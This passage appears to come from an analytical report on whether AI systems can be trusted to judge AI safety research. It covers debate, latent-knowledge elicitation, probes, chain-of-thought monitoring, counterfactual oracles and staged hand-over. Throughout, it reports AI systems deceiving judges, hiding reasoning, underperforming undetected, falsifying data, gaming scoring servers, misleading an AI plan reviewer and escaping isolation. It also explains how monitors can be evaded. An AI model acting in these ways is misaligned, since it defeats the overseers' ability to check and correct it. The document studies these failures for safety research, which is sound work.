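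Bob may also fail to notice the assumption. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, both debaters were the same model, so they probably shared most of their blind spots. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, AI debaters argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. If both copies mistakenly believe that their successor is safe, the one assigned to argue that it is unsafe may do so badly. Engels and colleagues add that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Rewarding only the winner discourages this in training, but a scheming system may still not care about winning when the debate is about its successor.

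Like other kinds of AI-assisted review, debate is therefore likely to be more useful for rejecting an unsound safety assessment than for confirming a sound one. In the three pairs of models where Elasky and colleagues found a benefit, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers with the critic's help, and rejected correct answers about as often as before. The critic could do this by producing definite evidence of a fault, such as an input that made a program fail. If Bob finds equally definite evidence of a fault in a safety assessment, people can act on it without trusting him. If he finds nothing, they learn much less, because nobody knows how often he would miss a fault in safety research.

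## Finding out what an AI believes

People would depend less on critics if they could trust the oracle's own answer. Researchers have tried to make this possible by finding out what an AI system believes, regardless of what it says, and by designing systems that have no reason to mislead anyone.

A belief here is an estimate that the system's own computations rely on. If a robot plans its route as though a door were locked, it believes the door is locked, even if it tells people otherwise. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the system considers most likely. An honest answer can therefore be false. For example, if a weather program relies on a jammed wind gauge and has no sign of the fault, it can honestly report calm weather during a gale.

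### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to find out what an AI system believes, using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's doors, locks and other machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI then searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people.

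Suppose the search finds a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage shows a diamond, so people approve the plan. But to forecast that footage correctly, the predictor may have had to represent both the theft and the picture. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge, because the system uses it but people cannot see it on camera.

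People could add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. At least two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- A translator finds the predictor's own estimate of where the diamond is and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and says that.

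When the thief has put up the picture, the translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". The two agree in every case that people can check, so more training data of the same kind won't separate them. Both would score 10,000 on 10,000 correctly labelled questions. But if people get 200 of the answers wrong in a predictable way, for instance whenever the light is poor, training favours the wrong reporter, because the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and still scores 10,000, while the translator scores 9,800.

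Friedl and colleagues prove general versions of both points. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn, every system that performs as well as possible in training will copy the evaluator's judgements. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make them elsewhere, feedback on a system's answers still cannot guarantee honesty.

The second result shows only that training could produce a human simulator. The proof assumes a training method that favours none of the systems that perform equally well, but real methods may favour some of them. A translator might be the simpler system, since it only has to look up one fact, while a human simulator has to model a person. But the predictor may not represent anything as simple as "the diamond is in the vault". If its concepts are very different from human ones, translating them could be harder than predicting what a person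 would say. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification and consider it crucial. Friedl and colleagues set it aside by assuming that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables.

Christiano and colleagues looked for solutions by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. The builder might propose giving people AI assistance to label harder cases, but the breaker can reply that the reporter will learn to simulate a person who has that assistance. They concluded that none of the richer sets of training data they considered solves the problem. In a talk announced in Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argued that even eliciting knowledge only in straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what a model knows or how to describe it, would go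 much of the way towards safe deployment.

### The same problem in a research verdict

In AI research, the diamond corresponds to a successor that is not scheming, and the footage corresponds to the papers and test results that people can read. Suppose the successor passes its tests because it recognises them as tests. An AI system that has analysed thousands of these tests might notice the pattern and use it to predict later results, while human reviewers see only good scores.

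People now ask this system whether the successor is safe. They have trained it on questions they could answer, such as whether an experiment leaked test answers or whether a model they had deliberately trained to misbehave was hiding something. The system warns them if the training produced a translator, but if it produced a human simulator, the system tells them what a careful reviewer would conclude from the scores. They would then mistake a repetition of their own opinion for independent confirmation.

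Friedl and colleagues give a similar example that researchers could test today. A system learns to judge whether code is correct by training on an engineer's labels, all of which are right. Given code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, it might report the fault, or it might call the code correct because the engineer would. Researchers who planted the fault can tell which happened, but they have no known answer to check against when the question is whether a real successor is scheming.

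### Reading internal states

Feedback on answers alone cannot guarantee honesty, so researchers also look inside the network. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that learns from labelled examples to recognise a pattern in these numbers. Mallen, Brumley and others (2024) trained models to give wrong answers on cue and found that probes could often still recover the right ones. But the researchers already knew the right answers and had created the dishonesty themselves.

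OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026). AI reviewers then read the model's reasoning and actions. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack on Hugging Face, the whole system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Such monitoring is useful for spotting a known kind of misbehaviour. But a probe for a mistaken or concealed belief about a successor's safety would need labelled examples of such beliefs, and people could supply only the cases they already understood.

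Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) presents a method that needs no labels. Its "Jacobian lens", or J-lens, looks for words that a model is disposed to say, now or later, even if it never says them. The researchers ran a model on a thousand pieces of text and measured how small changes to the activations at each layer affected the final layer, on average. They could then turn any activation into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary:

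scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

Here *h* is the activation, *J* is the average effect of that layer on the final one, and *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into words. The functions norm and softmax only rescale the numbers. The highest-scoring words are a short list of concepts the model is ready to express.

These lists sometimes contained things that the model's output did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lists pointed to a bug in code it was reading and marked suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. The lists from a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code included "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests, the lists included "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding representations brought out malicious tendencies, much as suppressing signs of test awareness did in Claude Mythos Preview. Hugging Face's *J-Space*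 reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method does not require access to Anthropic's models.

But a list of words doesn't show what a model believes. If "scheming" scored highly while an oracle was assessing its successor, the oracle might believe that the successor was scheming, or that it wasn't, or it might only be processing the question. The lens also reads only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. It misses most of a model's processing. Models still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences when the part it captures was suppressed, though they struggled with complex reasoning. An alarming word is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

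Karvonen, Chua and others (2025) avoid the problem of isolated words by training language models to take questions about activations and answer them in ordinary sentences. The answers from these "activation oracles" are easier to understand, but the oracles are reporters of the kind that Christiano and colleagues describe. People can train them only on questions whose answers are already known, and must hope that the oracles stay accurate on the others.

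Developers can also change what the lens shows. The Anthropic researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity". Removing the representations behind those words largely undid the improvement, which is good evidence that the lens finds representations that affect behaviour. But the experiment also suggests that reassuring words would be less informative after such training, because the developers had in effect put them there.

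Another weakness of experiments that alter a model's activations is that the model may notice the change. Researchers at LawZero, a non-profit co-led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, disturbed the activations of open models at one sentence and asked them which sentence it was. The models detected the disturbance easily and often located it with perfect accuracy. A more capable model might similarly recognise that someone was experimenting on it, which would make its behaviour in the experiment a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

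### What written reasoning still reveals

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" is in ordinary sentences, so people and AI monitors can read it much more easily than activations. A model is monitorable if a reader can tell from such evidence what it is doing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at controlling how they wrote their reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning will have trouble hiding anything in it.

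GPT-6 Astra, released six months later, was much better at it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a model has to solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When chains of thought were about a thousand tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something other than the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought, then gave the right answer.

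Astra also revealed less when nobody had told it to hide anything. OpenAI had a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The second model did worse than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes none. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra reasoned at greater length, but not on one set of health questions. There, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. An oracle's reasons for a favourable verdict could mislead people in the same way, although in these tests Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did.

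Written reasoning remains informative when a task is too hard to do without it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. However, models can do more and more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes without any written reasoning, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging a whole research programme presumably takes much more thought, so an oracle would probably still have to write down much of its reasoning, but it might not need to write any down to decide to leave out one awkward result.

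This matters especially for safety research. OpenAI points out that if a model did such research badly on purpose, its actions alone might look like honest failure, but its chain of thought could help show whether the failure was deliberate. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when the testers told it to try. OpenAI stresses that such findings come largely from tests where it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

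People who cannot rely on a model's reasoning have to rely more on how it behaves in tests. In a simulated research task run by the evaluator Apollo Research, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in other runs Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, in as many as half of the samples at the highest setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

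The decline will probably continue. In November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and colleagues, examined models' ability to reason without writing and their ability to control what they write, as proxies for monitorability. Models that were better at predicting text before further training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to a model's design also improved this ability. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes one recent change at OpenAI that lets a model compute for longer before it writes each token. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Since developers want most of these things for other reasons, Pachocki and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

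Neither proxy measures deception. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. It also reports an earlier finding that a smaller model that writes out long reasoning sometimes matches a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so a company could pay more for an oracle whose reasoning people can read.

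### Oracles with nothing to gain

If people cannot reliably detect a misleading answer, they might instead remove the system's reasons for giving one. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an early version of this idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They considered ways to control an oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, such as isolating it physically and restricting what it may say. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Its answers can affect the world because people act on them.

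An oracle can mislead people even if it is rewarded only for being right. Suppose a safety team has an 80% chance of finishing a set of tests by December if nobody interferes. The company asks an oracle whether the team will succeed, and the oracle gets one point for a correct answer. If it predicts failure, the company cancels the project, which makes the prediction true. If it predicts success, people relax and the chance of success falls to 70%. Its expected score is 1 point for predicting failure and 0.7 for predicting success, so it does best by predicting failure.

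Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) to remove this incentive. After the oracle has answered, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone. Only then does an automatic system wait for the outcome and score the answer. If people do read the answer, the oracle receives a fixed reward, say zero, whatever it said. With a probability *ε* that nobody reads the answer, its expected reward is

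*ε* × (expected score if nobody reads the answer) + (1 − *ε*) × 0.

What people do after reading the answer no longer affects the reward. In the example, the oracle's expected reward is 0.8*ε* for predicting success and 0.2*ε* for predicting failure, so it predicts success. But its answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, where the chance of success is 80%. Once people have read the prediction, the chance is only 70%.

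The design also assumes that the oracle pursues this reward, cares about only one question at a time and cannot interfere with the process that hides the answers. Training might produce a system with some other goal that earns the same score, for much the same reason that it might produce a human simulator. An oracle that cared about its score on later questions could use the answers people do read to make those questions easier.

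Scoring is the greatest obstacle to using a counterfactual oracle to judge AI research. The oracle could forecast next year's benchmark results, because a computer can compare the forecast with the outcome. But the automatic system could score an answer about whether a successor is scheming only if it had a reliable way to detect scheming, and people who had that would not need the oracle. People would also have to proceed without seeing the oracle's warning whenever the process hid it, which is reasonable for a minor forecast but reckless when deciding whether to deploy a dangerous system.

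### Scientist AI

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to avoid giving the oracle any goal in the first place. Their Scientist AI would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. The design has three stages:

1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. The sentence "this test detects scheming" becomes "a certain paper claimed that this test detects scheming". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as facts.
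2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given all these data. It has to consider whether each claim is true as one possible explanation of why somebody made it.
3. Separate code decides whether to release an answer, and withholds it if the Predictor considers the risk of harm too high.

The rewriting in the first stage is meant to prevent the Predictor from becoming a human simulator. People can ask it "Would a reviewer call this system safe?" or "Is this system safe?", and the two questions should get different answers. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor will also make this distinction on subjects where the data contain many claims and few established facts. Whether an AI system is scheming is one such subject, so an oracle for AI research would depend heavily on this assumption.

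Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers. It learns from a fixed set of data, and developers are not allowed to choose between versions based on their effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, which still seeks a reward, the Predictor should be unlikely to develop any preferences.

They support this with a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

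probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If all the Predictors that training could start from were grouped by how well they fit the data, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If *C* were 100 million, the bound would be 10%, which is too high to be reassuring. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which random networks would almost never make. They also argue that *C* is small because training never rewards harmful consequences.

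The argument for a small *C* is easier to doubt. A network that pursued a goal of its own might also be good at prediction, and training could favour it by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to either reveal its goal in the explanations that accompany its answers or make a pattern of errors that training penalises. They concede that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is not fully solved, because a network could hold beliefs that it cannot put into words.

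The guarantee also does not cover much of what could go wrong with a verdict on research. It concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but a single, moderately overoptimistic safety assessment might be enough to get a dangerous system released. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its formal case rests on assumptions and does not cover honest mistakes, misuse or larger systems built around the Predictor. The 2026 results are mathematical. Bengio and colleagues state what the data-rewriting software must achieve but do not supply a finished method. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

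### An honest oracle can be mistaken

Suppose all of this worked and people had an oracle that reported exactly what it believed. They could give it the ten favourable papers that share an assumption. Scientist AI is well suited in principle to judging these papers, because it would treat them as ten claims that one false assumption might explain. But the chance of scheming in that example depended almost entirely on how likely the assumption was to be false, which the papers could not show. Two honest oracles that started with different estimates of that likelihood would give different verdicts.

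The wording of the question matters too. By Friedl and colleagues' definition, an honest oracle answers "Is the successor scheming?" with whichever of "yes" and "no" it considers more probable. It would therefore answer "no" whether it put the chance of scheming at 40% or 0.1%. People would have to ask for the probability itself, and they would still need evidence that the oracle's probabilities were accurate before acting on them.

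## Handing over judgement in stages

People might trust an AI system's judgement a little at a time, as an employer does with a new recruit. Acting on an AI's judgement without being able to check it is called deference. Several safety researchers have proposed plans in which people defer more as each generation of AI systems helps them assess the next.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan of this kind, a chain of overall safety assessments. They based it loosely on proposals by Jan Leike, Joshua Clymer and Joe Carlsmith, who disagree about what people must show before handing work over and what people should keep for themselves.

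### What people must show, and what they keep

In March 2022, Leike proposed in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, that researchers could aim for something less ambitious than solving alignment once and for all. They could build a "minimal viable product", an AI system just good enough to help them find better alignment methods. The next year, OpenAI gave a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever four years to carry out a similar plan. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the goal as a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability, which would then solve the rest of the problem. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". People would have to establish that the first AI researcher was trustworthy. They would also keep evaluating its research, which Leike expects to be easier than producing it.

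Carlsmith takes up Leike's idea and specifies that the AI system must safely do every kind of thinking that alignment research involves, at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that such a system is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. Its builders would need a way to evaluate the research, including the conceptual part. They would also need to prevent scheming, or get good research out of systems that scheme, and to provide enough time, computing power and staff.

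In Carlsmith's version, people would still have a role after AI systems reached this standard. The systems could work without waiting for approval, while people evaluated the results and stepped in when they found a problem. He uses the term "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good.

Clymer's version, from 2025, concentrates on that point. Suppose AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks every day, which is 20 working years of research. A person may still have to approve each release, but could not tell if the agents were inventing their safety results. Clymer would say that this company has already handed over, whatever its procedures require. He therefore asks when handing over is safer than keeping human overseers, who also make mistakes and leak secrets. He gives two conditions:

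- The AI systems are more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters for the job.
- They are more trustworthy than those people, meaning that they are about as safe as they appear to be in tests.

Clymer expects the second condition to be harder to establish. Developers could argue that the systems are not faking good behaviour and will work to stay aligned. They could also have the systems monitor one another, so that misbehaviour would require several of them to conspire. A third argument is that AI systems have already studied the question so thoroughly under human supervision that more study would be unlikely to change the answer. Developers could also offer rewards for good conduct, as they do with human staff. Clymer would combine these arguments because each has weaknesses.

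Clymer also considers asking an AI system whether people should trust it. Even if the system were probably honest and an excellent forecaster, people would not know which considerations it ought to think through before answering. He would therefore use its answer only alongside other evidence.

A later version, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from February 2026, leaves more control with people. They would still make the long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the world, and the AI systems would have to accept correction and shutdown. People could also go on making strategic decisions until AI systems were good enough at them. Redwood Research recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme.

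### From work people can check to work they cannot

In all these versions, people test an AI system on work they can check and then rely on it for work they can't, so they need some reason to expect its good behaviour to carry over.

Carlsmith points out that people can evaluate the process that produced a piece of research as well as the research itself. A patient who cannot judge a diagnosis can still ask about the doctor's training and past results. Similarly, researchers can study how an AI system's behaviour changes as tasks become harder to check, and use the results to predict its behaviour on tasks they cannot check at all.

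Bowkis and colleagues give an example of how such a prediction could fail. Developers want an AI system that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't easily score such experiments, so they train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The system may learn a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it may only learn to predict their results. To find out which has happened, the developers would have to judge the experiments it designs, which they could not do in the first place.

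Clymer proposes keeping each step small. He argues that if a system has behaved safely in similar situations and is not faking, a sudden change in its behaviour would be odd. A system that people trust with three-month projects could build and test one that handles six-month projects, which could then build and test one for year-long projects. After seven doublings the systems would be handling 32-year projects, although none would have assessed a successor whose projects were more than twice as long as its own.

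Small steps help only if small errors do not accumulate. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a gentle push, because AI systems that wanted to stay aligned would look for faults in themselves and repair them. Redwood Research describes a similar "Basin of Good Deference", in which systems that started out aligned and wise enough would make their successors more so. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but not that developers could easily reach it. Without such a basin, each generation could drift a little further from what people wanted, in changes too small to notice.

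Some of the work also differs in kind from anything people have checked. Deciding whether to build a system far more capable than any person differs from a three-month project in more than length. Redwood Research adds that some of these actions are too risky to try even once as a test. The real work might also involve hundreds of thousands of copies running for months, so developers would have to test the systems on a much smaller scale.

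Developers would also have to decide what to do when a test catches a system faking. Suppose half of all newly trained systems would scheme, and a test catches 90% of these with no false alarms. If the developers discard every system it catches, 50 safe systems and 5 schemers out of every 100 pass, so about 9% of the systems that pass are schemers. If they instead retrain the schemers until the alarm stops, those systems may learn only to avoid the alarm, and as many as half of the systems that pass could be schemers. Discarding them is safer but expensive, since the developers must train new systems by a different method. The 9% also depends on how many schemers the test misses, which would be hard to measure.

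### Weak models that teach strong ones

Researchers can study this step on a small scale by using a weak AI model in place of people and a stronger one in place of the system they would have to supervise. Burns and others introduced this experiment in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalisation. The weak model labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and the strong model trains on those labels. The strong model may merely copy the weak model's answers, mistakes included, but researchers hope it will learn the intended task and do it better than the weak model can.

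The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score here is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. With a teacher score of 60%, a student score of 75% and a best possible score of 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes didn't lower the student's score.

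A student can outdo its teacher because it may already be able to tell good answers from bad ones, and only needs to know that people want it to make this distinction. Random mistakes by the teacher form no pattern for the student to learn, but if the teacher consistently prefers longer answers, the student may learn that preference too, much as the reporter in the vault example might learn to simulate a person watching the camera.

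Researchers also need correct labels to calculate the PGR, and people supervising a superhuman system would not have them. A high PGR shows that a method worked on tasks with known answers. Relying on the method beyond those tasks requires the same kind of generalization that the experiment was designed to study.

### AI agents that studied weak supervision

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported an experiment in which AI agents tried to raise the PGR themselves. The student, about eight times the size of its teacher, had to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared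 their findings on a forum.

The score of 0.97 probably overstates the agents' ability, because they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and so partly fitted their methods to the test. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Some worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Limits on submissions prevented this only when they were extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

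The agents found other shortcuts in mathematics and programming. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected these shortcuts and disqualified the entries. But none of the researchers had predicted them. Some also worked on test questions chosen to differ from the training questions, so the usual check for overfitting would not have exposed them.

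The honest methods transferred only partly. The best one achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where the best human-tuned method scored about half as much. The second best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, performance rose by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues describe it as one that had scored 0.78. The test was a single trial with a simple set-up, so other methods might do better.

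People could still understand everything the agents proposed, and Wen and colleagues spent far less time checking the ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. That supports Leike's principle for research with a clear score. Wen and colleagues expect the ideas to become harder to understand eventually if developers reward agents only for results.

Anthropic chose this problem because a solution could help with the next stage. If agents found a method for weak supervisors to train strong models on any subject, people could use it to train AI systems to judge fuzzy research tasks. The mixed transfer results suggest that the agents have not found such a method yet.

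### Repairing known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours on each of ten known faults, such as sycophancy and deception. They invented training methods and tested them on small models. For every fault, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.

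For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one fault, covering seven of the faults between them. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea for each fault. The paper acknowledges that this comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea. But in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents made faster progress when people gave each one a different, deliberately vague direction. It is therefore unclear how much human guidance still adds.

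An automated monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans, for instance by describing a forbidden step as something harmless. None of the methods that the paper reports as best for a fault came from cheating. But the agents and the model that confirmed the cheating were both Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots, and the true rate could be higher.

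Another experiment comes close to a single stage of the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on Epoch AI's index (158 against 156). Over about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples. The model trained on it scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

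A weaker system can thus do useful alignment work on a stronger one, at least when the two are close in ability. The scores overstate this result, because the early version had already received some alignment training, and the 65% was the best result on the same audit that had guided the search. People had also decided which faults to look for and how to measure them, whereas the assessors in the staged plan would have to consider faults that nobody has listed. The paper suggests training a model to predict the faults of each new generation from what developers knew about earlier ones. Developers could test such a model on past generations, whose faults they now know.

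### Tests with the answers held back

Bowkis and colleagues suggest tests that use finished research or tasks that only specialists can judge. These tests could also show whether people can rely on an AI system when they can't check its work. Suppose researchers collect 200 published claims in chemistry that chemists have settled, and ask physicists to judge them with the help of an AI system. The system is right about 170 of the claims, and the physicists are right about 173. They score well, but if they never overruled the system when it was right, they caught only 3 of its 30 mistakes and otherwise followed its advice. The share of mistakes caught, here 10%, therefore measures oversight much better than overall accuracy does.

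Researchers can use such tests to compare methods like debate, or different ways of dividing work between people and AI systems. They can also vary the gap in knowledge between the overseers and the experts. Carlsmith finds it hard to imagine any current method that would let ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory. If that gap proved too wide, people would have little reason to think that experts could oversee a system far more capable than they are.

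Clymer suggests testing a system on finished research by leaving a year or two of AI safety research out of its training data and then asking it to make the same progress. Bowkis and colleagues would give a system the notes, code and meeting records from part of a completed project and compare how well it and human researchers continue the work. They would also test AI systems on predicting groups of related events, because a system that judges each event well may still misjudge how likely the events are to happen together, a mistake it would need to avoid when combining ten papers that share an assumption.

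Researchers mostly publish what worked, so an AI system could do well on a test based on finished research by being optimistic about every project. Researchers would need to include failures in the test. These are easier to find when AI agents do the research, because the agents record every failed attempt.

Strong assurance would take many tests. If a system has a chance *p* of making a serious mistake on each one, it gets through *n* independent tests without a mistake with probability

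(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 5%, this falls below 5% after 59 tests, so 59 flawless results would be good evidence that the system errs less than 5% of the time. Showing that it errs less than 1% of the time would take 299 flawless results. Researchers could assemble 299 chemistry questions, but not 299 finished research programmes that are each large enough to resemble an overall safety assessment. Even if they could, the evidence would apply only to tasks like those in the test.

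### How the risks add up

These error rates matter because the plan repeats the same judgement. Suppose that at each of ten generations there is a 5% chance that the assessment wrongly clears a dangerous system and nobody notices. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Real generations would not be independent, because each would learn from similar data, use methods inherited from its predecessors and help to assess its successor. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how some simple kinds of dependence would change the total.

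| Chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system | Chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations |
|---|---|
| 5% each time, independently | 40% |
| 5% each time, partly from a 2% chance of a flaw shared by all ten | 28% |
| 5% each time, entirely from a flaw shared by all ten | 5% |
| 5% at first, then half as much each time | 10% |
| 5% at first, then one percentage point more each time | 63% |

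A shared flaw lowers the total because the mistakes occur together, in fewer possible histories, but it also makes them harder to correct. If the mistakes were independent and the next generation had a 50% chance of catching each one in time, the total would fall from 40% to 22%. A generation with the same flaw as its predecessor would not catch the mistake. A wrongly cleared scheming system would be worse still, because it would help assess its successor and might deliberately clear another schemer.

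The last two rows correspond to different views of the staged plan. If Redwood Research is right about a basin, each generation would be better than the last at judging its successor, and most of the risk would come at the start. Redwood guesses that, after a good initial hand-over, AI systems with about a month's lead over outside threats would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks. If assessments instead become harder as systems become more capable, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, most of the risk would come later, when people could do least about it. No experiment has yet followed enough generations to show which view is closer to the truth.

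### The last hand-over

Conitzer's objection, that creating the system that takes over is itself alignment work, still applies to the staged plan. Even if people divide the earlier work into stages, they still have to get that last step right, and he doubts they can without a clear idea of what might go wrong. Leading AI models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated them.

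Conitzer allows one possible exception. If AI systems could faithfully simulate people, human judgement would still guide the work. Clymer similarly suggests having AI systems imitate the members of a safety team, do several years' worth of research and recommend whether to hand over. People would check a sample of the records to see whether the simulated researchers had behaved as the real ones would. But an imperfect simulation depends on what the system has learned about people, and Conitzer points out that developers would already have been relying on this kind of learning to align it. They would have to verify the simulation before they could trust its recommendation on whether to hand over.

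Supporters of the plan reply that human researchers may be too slow to do the work alone. Carlsmith fears that AI systems will greatly accelerate capability research while a small number of people still limit the pace of safety research. Clymer calculates that agents working ten times as fast as people would do five years of research in six months. Redwood Research thinks that deferring fully to AI systems is probably the best option for developers who are in a great hurry and cannot gain more time, but it says that this would pose huge risks and that more time would be far better.

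This reply is strongest if nobody can slow down capability research. With a few more years, people could run more of the tests described above, find out whether trust carries over from one generation to the next, and hand over less at once. Carlsmith supports slowing down but thinks it unwise to count on a long pause. Conitzer calls reliance on automated alignment a "Hail Mary", although he considers it better than nothing if companies are going to let AI systems improve themselves anyway.

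People could also stop partway. Carlsmith allows that even AIs that do research as well as the best human experts might not be able to make a superintelligence safe. They could still help show that the problem was too hard, and that evidence might persuade companies and governments to hold back. For this to work, people would have to recognise an unfavourable assessment and be willing to act on it while competitors continued.

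## Keeping people able to understand

Under a staged hand-over, people would eventually stop following the research. Other proposals are meant to keep them able to follow it. Chan and colleagues describe the problem as an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. By oversight they mean understanding the research and using that understanding to control it.

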